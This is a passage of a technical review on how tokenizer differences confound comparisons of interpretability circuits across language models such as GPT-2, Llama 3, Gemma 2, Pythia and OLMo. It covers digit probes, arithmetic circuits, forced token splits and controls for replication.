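| whole numbers | whole numbers | 85.3% | all three |

The format of the answer therefore affects what the model represents before it answers. This is good evidence that the contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 comes at least partly from their tokenizers. Unlike the 2025 abstract, the 2026 paper describes the earlier result as three digit pathways in one kind of model and only one in the other.

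Baeumel and colleagues go further and call the differences "largely invariant" to how the question is tokenized. That holds for how reliably the models learned, but not for everything the researchers measured. For the best models that answered in whole numbers, splitting the question into digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%.

The format of the question also mattered in a repeat of the experiment with numbers in the normal order, where carries force the model to look ahead. In models that wrote the answer digit by digit, a probe could identify the second digit before the first was written 29% of the time if the question was also split into digits, and 69% of the time if its numbers were left whole. Chance is about 10%.

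These are tiny models trained only on addition. Baeumel and colleagues say that they can't predict how large the effect is in models such as Llama 3, and that direct evidence at that scale is still missing.

### Similar number representations, whatever the tokenizer

Models with different tokenizers may still represent numbers in similar ways. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) provides some early evidence. It reports attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 that turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". It also reports "mod 10" features in Pythia 1.4B, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to a number's last digit. One of these features was active for "2", "32", "172" and even "February".

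"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" provides weaker evidence across tokenizers than its list of models suggests. It studies the mod 10 features mainly in Pythia, and its test for successor heads only works on single-token inputs. Llama 2 has no single tokens for the numbers from 10 to 200, so the test can't show how its heads treat those numbers.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, compared two tokenizers more directly. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers from 1 to 2000 and trained probes on the residual stream at each number's last token. Each probe tried to place one digit on a circle:

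circle(t) = [cos(2πt / 10), sin(2πt / 10)]

The probes map each digit to a point on a circle, where 9 is next to 0. Averaged over all but the first few layers, they recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral. Probes for most other bases were right less than 20% of the time, and a single probe for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time. Mistral receives the digits separately, but Llama 3 has to learn which digits its number tokens stand for.

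Llama 3's mistakes follow the same pattern. When Levy and Geva asked it to add several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit, and it was often not the last digit. A typical wrong answer is 823 when the correct sum is 833, even though 834 would be closer in value.

To test whether Llama 3 uses these representations, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change it by 5. For example, moving the tens digit in "375 + 0 =" should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 15% of the time for hundreds and units and 10% for tens, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half of the answers were at least close to the intended number. The digit circles therefore influence the answer, but the model probably has other sources of the same information. Levy and Geva did this experiment only in Llama 3, so the evidence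 that Mistral uses its digit circles is correlational.

Training on ordinary text may be enough to produce such similarities. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on text with Llama 3's tokenizer and could predict a number's last digit from its token's vector with accuracy well above chance. They also trained models only on addition. Models that added numbers of up to nine digits, which take several tokens, learned clear last-digit features. Models that added only one-token numbers did not learn these features reliably, and what they learned varied between training runs.

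Fu and colleagues explain that a sum of several tokens has to wrap around at 1,000 within each token. For example, if the lowest groups are 700 and 600, the model writes 300 and carries 1. A one-token sum never wraps around. But the one-token task also had only about 500,000 distinct problems, and the models saw each one roughly 1,000 times, so memorization could have contributed.

Models that represent numbers similarly can still use different circuits for arithmetic. For example, Llama 3 and Mistral can both store 347 as three digits but differ in when they add each pair of digits.

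### A boundary that depends on one-token answers

The most precise account of when Llama 3 8B determines a sum assumes that the answer is one token. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) used prompts such as "Calculate: 347+231 = ", read only the next token, and copied the residual stream from a run on one sum into a run on another. Through layer 16, copying every position except the last transferred the answer about 99% of the time, and copying the last position alone never did. From layer 17 on, copying the last position alone always transferred it.

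Attention becomes unnecessary at almost the same depth. Removing it from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of the answers correct, while removing it from layer 17 onwards left almost none correct. Yan puts the boundary sometimes at layer 16 and sometimes at layer 17, so a replicator should allow for a one-layer difference. The boundary agrees well with the layers where Baeumel and colleagues saw the two numbers reach the last token.

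The same experiment would measure something else in a model that writes one digit at a time. Suppose a researcher copies the last position's late-layer state from 261 + 512 into 347 + 231. Llama 3 should answer 773. Gemma 2 should write 7 as its first digit, but it may then compute the remaining digits from the original numbers and answer 778. That would look like a precise change to the hundreds circuit, even though the researcher had replaced the entire state at that position. Yan warns that the boundary may change with other tokenizers or longer answers, because attention can affect the answer again when the model generates later tokens.

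Yan's results also suggest that the digit circuits within Llama 3 are not fully independent. Yan could change 423 to 453 by subtracting a direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding one for 5. But directions learned from sums with one hundreds digit mostly failed on sums with another, unless Yan first rotated them to fit. The model's representation of the tens digit therefore depends on the hundreds digit. This may be one reason the swaps in the 2025 study often failed, since they combined activations from sums with different digits throughout.

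### What a shared benchmark can compare

Mueller and colleagues avoided the problem in the MIB benchmark by excluding Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 from the search for arithmetic circuits, because both models give each digit its own token. The benchmark's arithmetic data has about 75,000 additions and subtractions of one- and two-digit numbers in six wordings, such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is:". GPT-2 small got 0% of the additions and 9% of the subtractions right, so it had no working circuit to find. Llama 3.1 8B is therefore the only model with arithmetic circuit scores, and the benchmark can't show whether Llama's circuit resembles any other model's.

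Leaving models out is at least an explicit choice, but many papers compare models that split numbers differently without mentioning it. In their 2026 survey of 120 papers on numerical reasoning, Baeumel and colleagues found 83 that did this and only 11 that mentioned how the models split numbers.

Mueller and colleagues did include Gemma 2 2B in a separate test for a representation of the carry. In 17 + 25 = 42, the units carry 1 into the tens. Replacing the model's representation of that carry with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should make the model answer 32. With a method that learns which directions to replace, Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer 66% of the time at its best layer. Gemma 2 2B did so 37% of the time, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance.

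Mueller and colleagues think the tokenizers probably explain this difference, but Gemma 2 needs the carry too, because its first digit should be 3 or 4 depending on whether 7 + 5 exceeds 9. The Llama model is also about four times as large and solved 95% of the additions, compared with Gemma's 74%. They tested only problems that each model solved, which reduces the effect of the accuracy gap but not the difference in size. Running the same test on Gemma 2 9B, which adds almost perfectly, would show whether the carry is still missing in a model closer to Llama's size.

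## Separating tokenizer effects from other differences between models

The tokenizer is only one possible reason for Gemma 2 2B's failure on the carry test. Researchers have four ways to narrow down the cause of such a difference, and each holds something different fixed:

| Control | What stays the same | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that split alike in every model | The text, its tokens and their positions | How models handle split words, or how the tokenizer affected training |
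| One model, different splits | The text and the model's weights | How a model trained on those splits would behave |
| Models trained alike except for the tokenizer | Design, data sources, number of training tokens | Which feature of the tokenizer matters |
| Many existing models | Only the measurement | The cause, because tokenizer and family mostly change together |

### Prompts that split alike in every model

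The easiest control is to keep only prompts that every tokenizer splits in the same places. Xu did this for Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of 64 sets of MLP weights. Besides the indirect object and greater-than tasks, Xu tested whether the models could continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, and recall which city each of two people lives in.

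Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with the average over all prompts, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. On the indirect object task, the right name was the top prediction on 90.4% of prompts in Pythia, 87.8% in OLMo and 58.6% in OLMoE. Removing heads changed these figures by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
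|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads in the name movers' layers | +2.7 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads in the S-inhibition heads' layers | −4.4 | −6.6 | −10.6 |

Xu concludes that, across all four tasks, no two of the twelve task-model combinations had the same main cause with the same size of effect. Two effects are rarely the same size, so this standard is easy to meet. On the task about cities, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo (a fall of 32 points) and OLMoE (38 points), which looks more like agreement than disagreement.

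The three models also share more of the GPT-2 circuit than the table's list of main causes suggests. Removing the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE hardly changed its top predictions but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads matter in all three models by at least one of these measures, as they do in GPT-2. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone slightly improved performance, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads reversed the logit difference, from 4.00 to −0.47.

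The groups of heads also differ in size. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper that introduces the method, lists eight or nine previous-token heads per model, while the name-mover and S-inhibition groups have five each. Pythia 1B has 128 heads and the other two models have 256 each, so removing eight heads removes twice as large a share of Pythia's heads.

On the greater-than task, where all three models are almost always right, Xu selected the five heads that attend most selectively from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the start year. Removing them lowered accuracy by 68.6 points in Pythia, 4.6 in OLMoE and 0.6 in OLMo, while removing random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points in OLMoE and at most 0.2 in the other two models, so Xu names them as the main cause in OLMoE. But when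 measured by the average logit margin between right and wrong years, the five selected heads mattered slightly more in OLMoE, where the margin fell by 2.33 without them and by 2.21 without the previous-token heads. In OLMo, the margin fell by 1.98, from about 5.0, although accuracy barely changed.

#### How different the three tokenizers are

These differences can't come from how the prompts split, and they probably don't come from the tokenizers at all. At least two of the three tokenizer families Xu lists are nearly the same. Pythia uses the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later generation of OLMo models, the first generation used the same tokenizer with a few extra tokens to mask phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses. Xu's OLMo version, 0724, is slightly later than the ones named in that report, but it probably has the same tokenizer.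 OLMoE's tokenizer may be related too, since it comes from the same developer and also merges years in the 1900s. Comparing the three vocabulary files would settle the question.

Xu's study is therefore good evidence that circuits can look different even when the tokenizers are nearly the same, but weak evidence that shared single-token prompts are enough to make models with very different tokenizers, such as Pythia and Gemma 2, comparable.

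Even if the tokenizers differed more, this control would cover only how they split the prompt. A name that is one token in both vocabularies may still have appeared in different contexts during training. For example, if one tokenizer splits "Marina" into "Mar" and "ina", its model was trained on "Mar" as part of many names, while a model with a single token for "Marina" was not. The filter also favors common names, so a circuit that works on the filtered names may not handle rarer ones the same way.

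#### The 13% baseline for GPT-2

Xu reports that "GPT-2 124M" gives the right name as its top prediction on only 13% of prompts and concludes that GPT-2 small can't do the task. This conflicts with every other measurement of GPT-2 small described so far. For example, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports a logit difference of 3.48, close to the original 3.56.

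In Xu's companion paper, "GPT-2 124M" refers to a different model, which has GPT-2 small's design but was trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the open-source nanoGPT code. Neither paper says whether this model produced the 13%. Until someone confirms the cause, the 13% is no reason to doubt the original circuit, and replicators should record exactly which weights they loaded.

### One model, different splits

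A researcher can bypass the tokenizer and give the model a different sequence of token IDs that spells the same text. Any change in the output must then come from how the text is split into tokens, because the weights and the text are the same.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this with three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks. They broke the canonical tokens into smaller ones at random, or all the way down to single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test on six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the share of normal performance that each model kept:

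| Model | Text | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | English | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 languages | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 languages | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 languages | 76.2% | 59.0% |

The two halves of the table use different tasks, so they are only loosely comparable. But Ghosh and Jyothi also found that models handled resplitting worse in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. In English too, models were more likely to get a question wrong after resplitting if it had more tokens per word. A replication that uses names from several languages could therefore find different effects for each language.

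Splitting numbers into tokens differently can even improve a model's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits from the right instead of the left, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on sums and differences of ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. They did this without the commas that Singh and Strouse had needed to force the same grouping.

#### Using forced splits to test a circuit

Forced splits are useful in circuit work because they can turn a familiar prompt into a split-name prompt without changing the name. Suppose "Mary" is one token and the vocabulary also contains "Mar" and "y". A test on the indirect object task could then go as follows:

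1. Trace the circuit on the ordinary prompts.
2. Replace every mention of both names with pieces, and pass the token IDs directly to the model. If the pieces go in as text, the tokenizer will join them again.
3. Measure the scores of both "Mary" and "Mar" as possible answers, along with their counterparts for the wrong name.
4. Trace the circuit again, and match positions by role.
5. As a control, leave the names whole and split a word that has no bearing on the answer, such as "store".

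The third step matters because the model could answer with either the split name or the single token. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models wrote ordinary tokens even after reading unusual ones. If that holds here, the model will read "Mar" and "y" but answer with the single token "Mary", and the original logit difference can still be used. The test would then measure how splitting a name affects reading it, separately from how it affects writing it. It could also distinguish heads that copy individual tokens, which should raise the logit of "Mar" or "y", from heads that copy whole names, which should raise the logit of "Mary".

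The same method could bring the greater-than task closer to its original form in Llama 3, which has a token for every number of up to three digits. A researcher could supply the start year 1732 as the two tokens 17 and 32, as GPT-2 receives it, and end the prompt with 17. The prompt would then contain one example of a two-digit token following another, which Haklay and colleagues' prompts did not. It is an open question whether one example is enough for the model to follow the final 17 with a two-digit token.

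#### Why unfamiliar splits are an imperfect stand-in

The high scores come from instruction-tuned models, whereas most circuit studies use base models. When Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 text in single characters, the models wrote words such as "haviin" and "hoome". They propose that both kinds of model understand the text but process it as misspelled text. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model treats the question and its own answer as separate turns and so doesn't copy the apparent mistakes. In their experiments, most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction tuning.

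A base model that fails when "Mary" is split into "Mar" + "y" may therefore be imitating bad spelling, in which case we would learn little from its failure about how it tracks names. Splitting "store" is a control for this. If it does as much damage as splitting the names, the cause is unusual tokens in general.

Even when accuracy is good, the model could be reaching the same answer through a different circuit. Forced splits are as unfamiliar to the model as Busigin and Pinter's artificial ones, while natural splits tend to occur in rarer names. It is better to test both, since a result that holds for forced splits of common names and natural splits of rarer names is unlikely to come from unfamiliar tokens or rare names alone.

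Ghosh and Jyothi found that a little further training on varied splits made models more robust, and that training on English alone helped in other languages. Such training could make forced splits less unusual as inputs to a base model, but it might also change the circuit, so the researcher would then have to trace the ordinary prompts again.

### Models trained alike except for the tokenizer

To isolate a tokenizer's effect on a model, researchers need models that differ only in their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues came close with TokSuite, a set of fourteen models that follow the design of Llama 3.2 1B. Their tokenizers include those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and the rest split equally among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

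Altıntaş and colleagues also matched the starting weights. They merged all fourteen vocabularies into one list and gave each string a starting vector, so if "Mary" is a token in two of the models, it begins training with the same vector in both.

The models were trained on different amounts of text, though, because a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others. The same number of tokens came to about 100 gigabytes of text for a byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. Matching the amount of text instead would have given the models different numbers of training steps, which Altıntaş and colleagues considered worse. As a check, they trained four extra models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text affected accuracy on ordinary questions but didn't explain differences in robustness.

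By robustness, they mean how well accuracy holds up when questions contain typing errors, missing accents, unusual formatting and similar changes. These are the average losses relative to unaltered questions:

| Tokenizer | Average loss | Loss with LaTeX formulas |
|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-2 | 25% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 | 26% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 | 26% | 26% |

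TokenMonster, which has only 32,000 tokens, all derived from English text, did best. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it helps to give a word the same tokens with or without a space or capital letter. The tokenizers that matter most for circuit replications had almost identical averages, though they differed more on particular kinds of text. Increasing model size made little difference. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 22% at 7 billion.

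These results concern the models' answers, and similar answers can come from different circuits. Xu, Venkatesh, Haklay and colleagues, and Mueller and colleagues all traced circuits in models from different developers, so nobody appears to have traced the indirect object circuit in TokSuite's models, even though those models are public.

A comparison could start with models that differ only in their tokenizers, using GPT-2's and Gemma 2's. Any difference between them on names that are one token in both would have to come from the tokenizer's effects on training, or from chance. The additional difference on names that only one tokenizer splits would show the effect of the split itself. The researcher would first have to check that models of this size and training can do the task.

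*2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes another useful pair of 1B models, each trained on 100 billion tokens from the same data source, one with the old OLMo tokenizer and the other with a new one that takes its vocabulary from GPT-4's. The new tokenizer raised the average on one set of benchmarks from 59.8 to 60.6 and another score from 34.8 to 35.2. The old tokenizer is nearly the same as Pythia's, and the new one's vocabulary comes from the same source as most of Llama 3's, so tracing circuits in these two models would come close to comparing Pythia and Llama 3 without their other differences.

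### Comparing many existing models

Without matched models, a researcher can compare many ordinary ones and check whether results vary with the tokenizer or with the model family. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, published in September 2026, does this for nineteen models. It gives each model the same token twice and records the most likely next token. If that token differs from the repeated one, the paper calls it the destination. Two models agree on a given token if their destinations for it are the same text.

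Being in the same family raised average agreement by 0.20, while having the same tokenizer raised it by 0.12. Matching models to families by their destinations also gave the correct family for ten of twelve models, where chance would give fewer than two. But models in a family usually share a tokenizer, so part of the family effect may be due to the shared tokenizer.

Comparing models that share a tokenizer but not a developer, or a developer but not a tokenizer, is more informative than adding models that differ in both. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Meta's OPT models reuse GPT-2's tokenizer and that MPT-7B-8k reuses Pythia's, although the developers differ in each case. The original GPT-2 prompts therefore have exactly the same tokens in OPT, so tokenization could not explain a different circuit there. Llama 2 and Llama 3 have the same developer but different tokenizers, although their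 training data also differ.

Adding models also shrinks the list of single tokens they all share, and one unusual tokenizer can remove almost all of it. The nineteen-model study began with twelve models that shared 3,471 strings. Adding one model with a vocabulary of 30,000 mostly non-Latin tokens would have left 152, while the nineteen models in the final comparison still shared 3,355. The paper suggests making a separate list for each pair of models, which keeps more words but means that different pairs use different prompts.

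The study also found a confound unrelated to tokenizers. Running the same weights in bfloat16 instead of the more precise float32 changed the destination for 2% of tokens in one model but 80% in another. A repeated token often leaves several continuations nearly tied, so ordinary prompts are probably less sensitive. Still, running both models in the same format takes little effort.

### Does architecture explain the Pythia and Qwen2.5 results?

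Venkatesh's finding that circuits are more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia rests on an observational comparison of only two families. Split words are unlikely to explain the difference. The filter on names rules them out for the indirect object task, and a similar gap appeared when the models copied from random tokens, which form no words to assemble. In the copying task, doing 80% of the possible damage took 22 and 28 removals in the two larger Pythia models and two to six in the Qwen2.5 models.

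Ruling out split words doesn't show that grouped-query attention is the cause, however. Venkatesh points out that removing a shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, six of a layer's twelve heads share each set. If removing one set has the same effect as removing six heads, the circuit will look more concentrated in Qwen2.5 even if the computation is equally spread out in both models. A fairer test would be to remove the output of one head at a time in Qwen2.5, or to remove heads in groups of six in Pythia.

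The location of the key heads is another reason for doubt. In the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, the most important head was in layer 0, both for the indirect object task and for recalling facts. Heads in the first layer may be necessary for almost any task. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that removing five random heads from layer 0 lowered accuracy at continuing sequences by an average of 57.5 points. Venkatesh removed random heads as a control on the indirect object task, but took them from the middle layers. Random heads from layer 0 would have been a better comparison.

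The scores also need checking. Venkatesh measured an average logit difference of 0.41 in Pythia 1.4B, so the right name was only about 1.5 times as likely as the wrong one. Xu measured 4.00 in the slightly smaller Pythia 1B. Different prompts might explain the gap, but a replicator should also check that the scored name tokens include the leading space. For fact recall, the paper's table lists one removal as enough in Qwen2.5 0.5B, while its text gives eight.

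Results from other models also count against a simple architectural explanation. All six models in Bhardia and colleagues' number-comparison study use grouped-query attention, yet the effects of their top heads varied widely. The architecture may still contribute, but the method of counting heads alone could produce much of the gap.

### How much circuits vary within one model

A difference between two models' circuits means little unless it is larger than the differences between circuits found in a single model. Those differences can be large, as they are for the indirect object task in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a circuit twice, the second time with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt. They shared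 only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit, which is close to the overlap expected by chance.

Removing either circuit left the rest of the model at about 46% accuracy, roughly chance for a choice between two names, so both circuits matter. But Chen and colleagues looked for circuits that differ as much as possible, so their result shows how different two valid circuits can be. Repeating an ordinary search would probably find circuits that overlap more. Their search also adjusts which connections to include until the remaining network does the task, so it might find a circuit that the full model seldom uses.

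Makou and colleagues give a better idea of ordinary variation. They repeated each search three times on prompts with equally common tokens and still found different circuits that did the same job. Circuits for rarer tokens were consistently larger, so a tokenizer that changes how common a name's tokens are could also change the circuit's size.

Makou and colleagues also found that how a circuit is tested can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections that the search rejected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Comparing two models therefore requires the same kind of test as well as the same search method. To confirm that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different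 components, and the method distinguished them.

Training the same model again can also produce a different circuit. In the companion paper, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed. All six versions learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, but they used different heads. In one version, removing four heads in layer 0 lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four heads in layers 6 and 7, which mattered in another version, changed nothing. The models were small and the task was artificial, but all six had the same tokenizer, design and training data. Most larger models exist in only one version, so nobody knows how much of the difference between Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B would remain if each developer trained its model again.

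#### Running the new prompts on GPT-2 too

Changing the prompt can also change the circuit. Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy" into the indirect object prompt for GPT-2 small, before the part in which John gives the drink, so that both names appear more than once. The new circuit contained all the original heads and shared 92% of its connections with the original. With another mention of Mary, the overlap fell to 85%. The circuits varied much less than those Chen and colleagues found, presumably because Nainani's search did not discourage overlap, but they varied within one model and with single-token names.

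The same study shows that the original circuit can score well without faithfully describing how the model works. On prompts with two extra mentions of Mary, the full model's logit difference fell to 1.23, but the original circuit on its own scored 3.17. The circuit outperformed the model because the test had removed the paths through which the repeated "Mary" would have lowered the logit difference.

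A replication that needs a new template, such as the greater-than prompt that stops before the end year, should therefore trace the circuit in three cases: GPT-2 on the old prompt, GPT-2 on the new prompt, and the new model on the new prompt. Suppose, hypothetically, that the MLPs account for 80% of the effect in GPT-2 on the old prompt, 60% in GPT-2 on the new prompt, and 55% in Llama 3 on the new prompt. Of the 25-point gap between the first and last figures, 20 points appear when the prompt changes in GPT-2, and the other 5 appear when the model changes. If repeated searches in GPT-2 also vary by 5 points, there is no evidence of a difference between the models.

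Repeating the circuit search with several lists of names and several random seeds shows how much the results vary within a model, and the difference between models can be compared with that range. The comparison has to use measures that apply to both models, such as the share of the effect that passes through name mover heads or the drop in logit difference when those heads are removed.

### From results to conclusions

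In the table, "differ" means by more than repeated searches and different prompts produce within one model.

| Pattern of results | What a researcher can conclude |
|---|---|
| Two models differ on prompts with the same tokens | The split of the prompt is not the cause. The tokenizer's effect on training and all other differences remain possible. |
| Two models differ although they have the same tokenizer | Something other than the tokenizer is enough to cause a difference, possibly just the training seed. |
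| Two models agree on single-token names and differ on names that one of them splits | The split probably matters. The extra components may assemble names, which the same names in another task can help show. |
| One model keeps its accuracy and its later heads' roles after a forced split, but uses more early components | The later part of the circuit works with split names, and the early components probably assemble them. |
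| One model fails after a forced split of the names and also after a forced split of an irrelevant word | Unfamiliar tokens disrupt the model. The test says nothing about how it handles names that its tokenizer normally splits. |
| One model fails only after a forced split of the names | The model needs the names intact or can't assemble these pieces. Names that split naturally are the next test. |
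| Models trained alike except for the tokenizer differ by more than repeated training runs do | The tokenizer is the cause, directly or through the amount of text the model saw. |
| Results follow family more closely than tokenizer across many models | Family is the better predictor. The tokenizer may still contribute. |
| GPT-2 changes as much as the new model when the template changes | The template explains the difference. |
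| Lists of components differ, but tests of function agree | The models may well use the same algorithm, and the lists are no evidence against it. |
| The new model fails the task, or GPT-2 fails it on the same prompts | No conclusion about the circuit until someone has checked the prompts, the scored tokens and the model's weights. |
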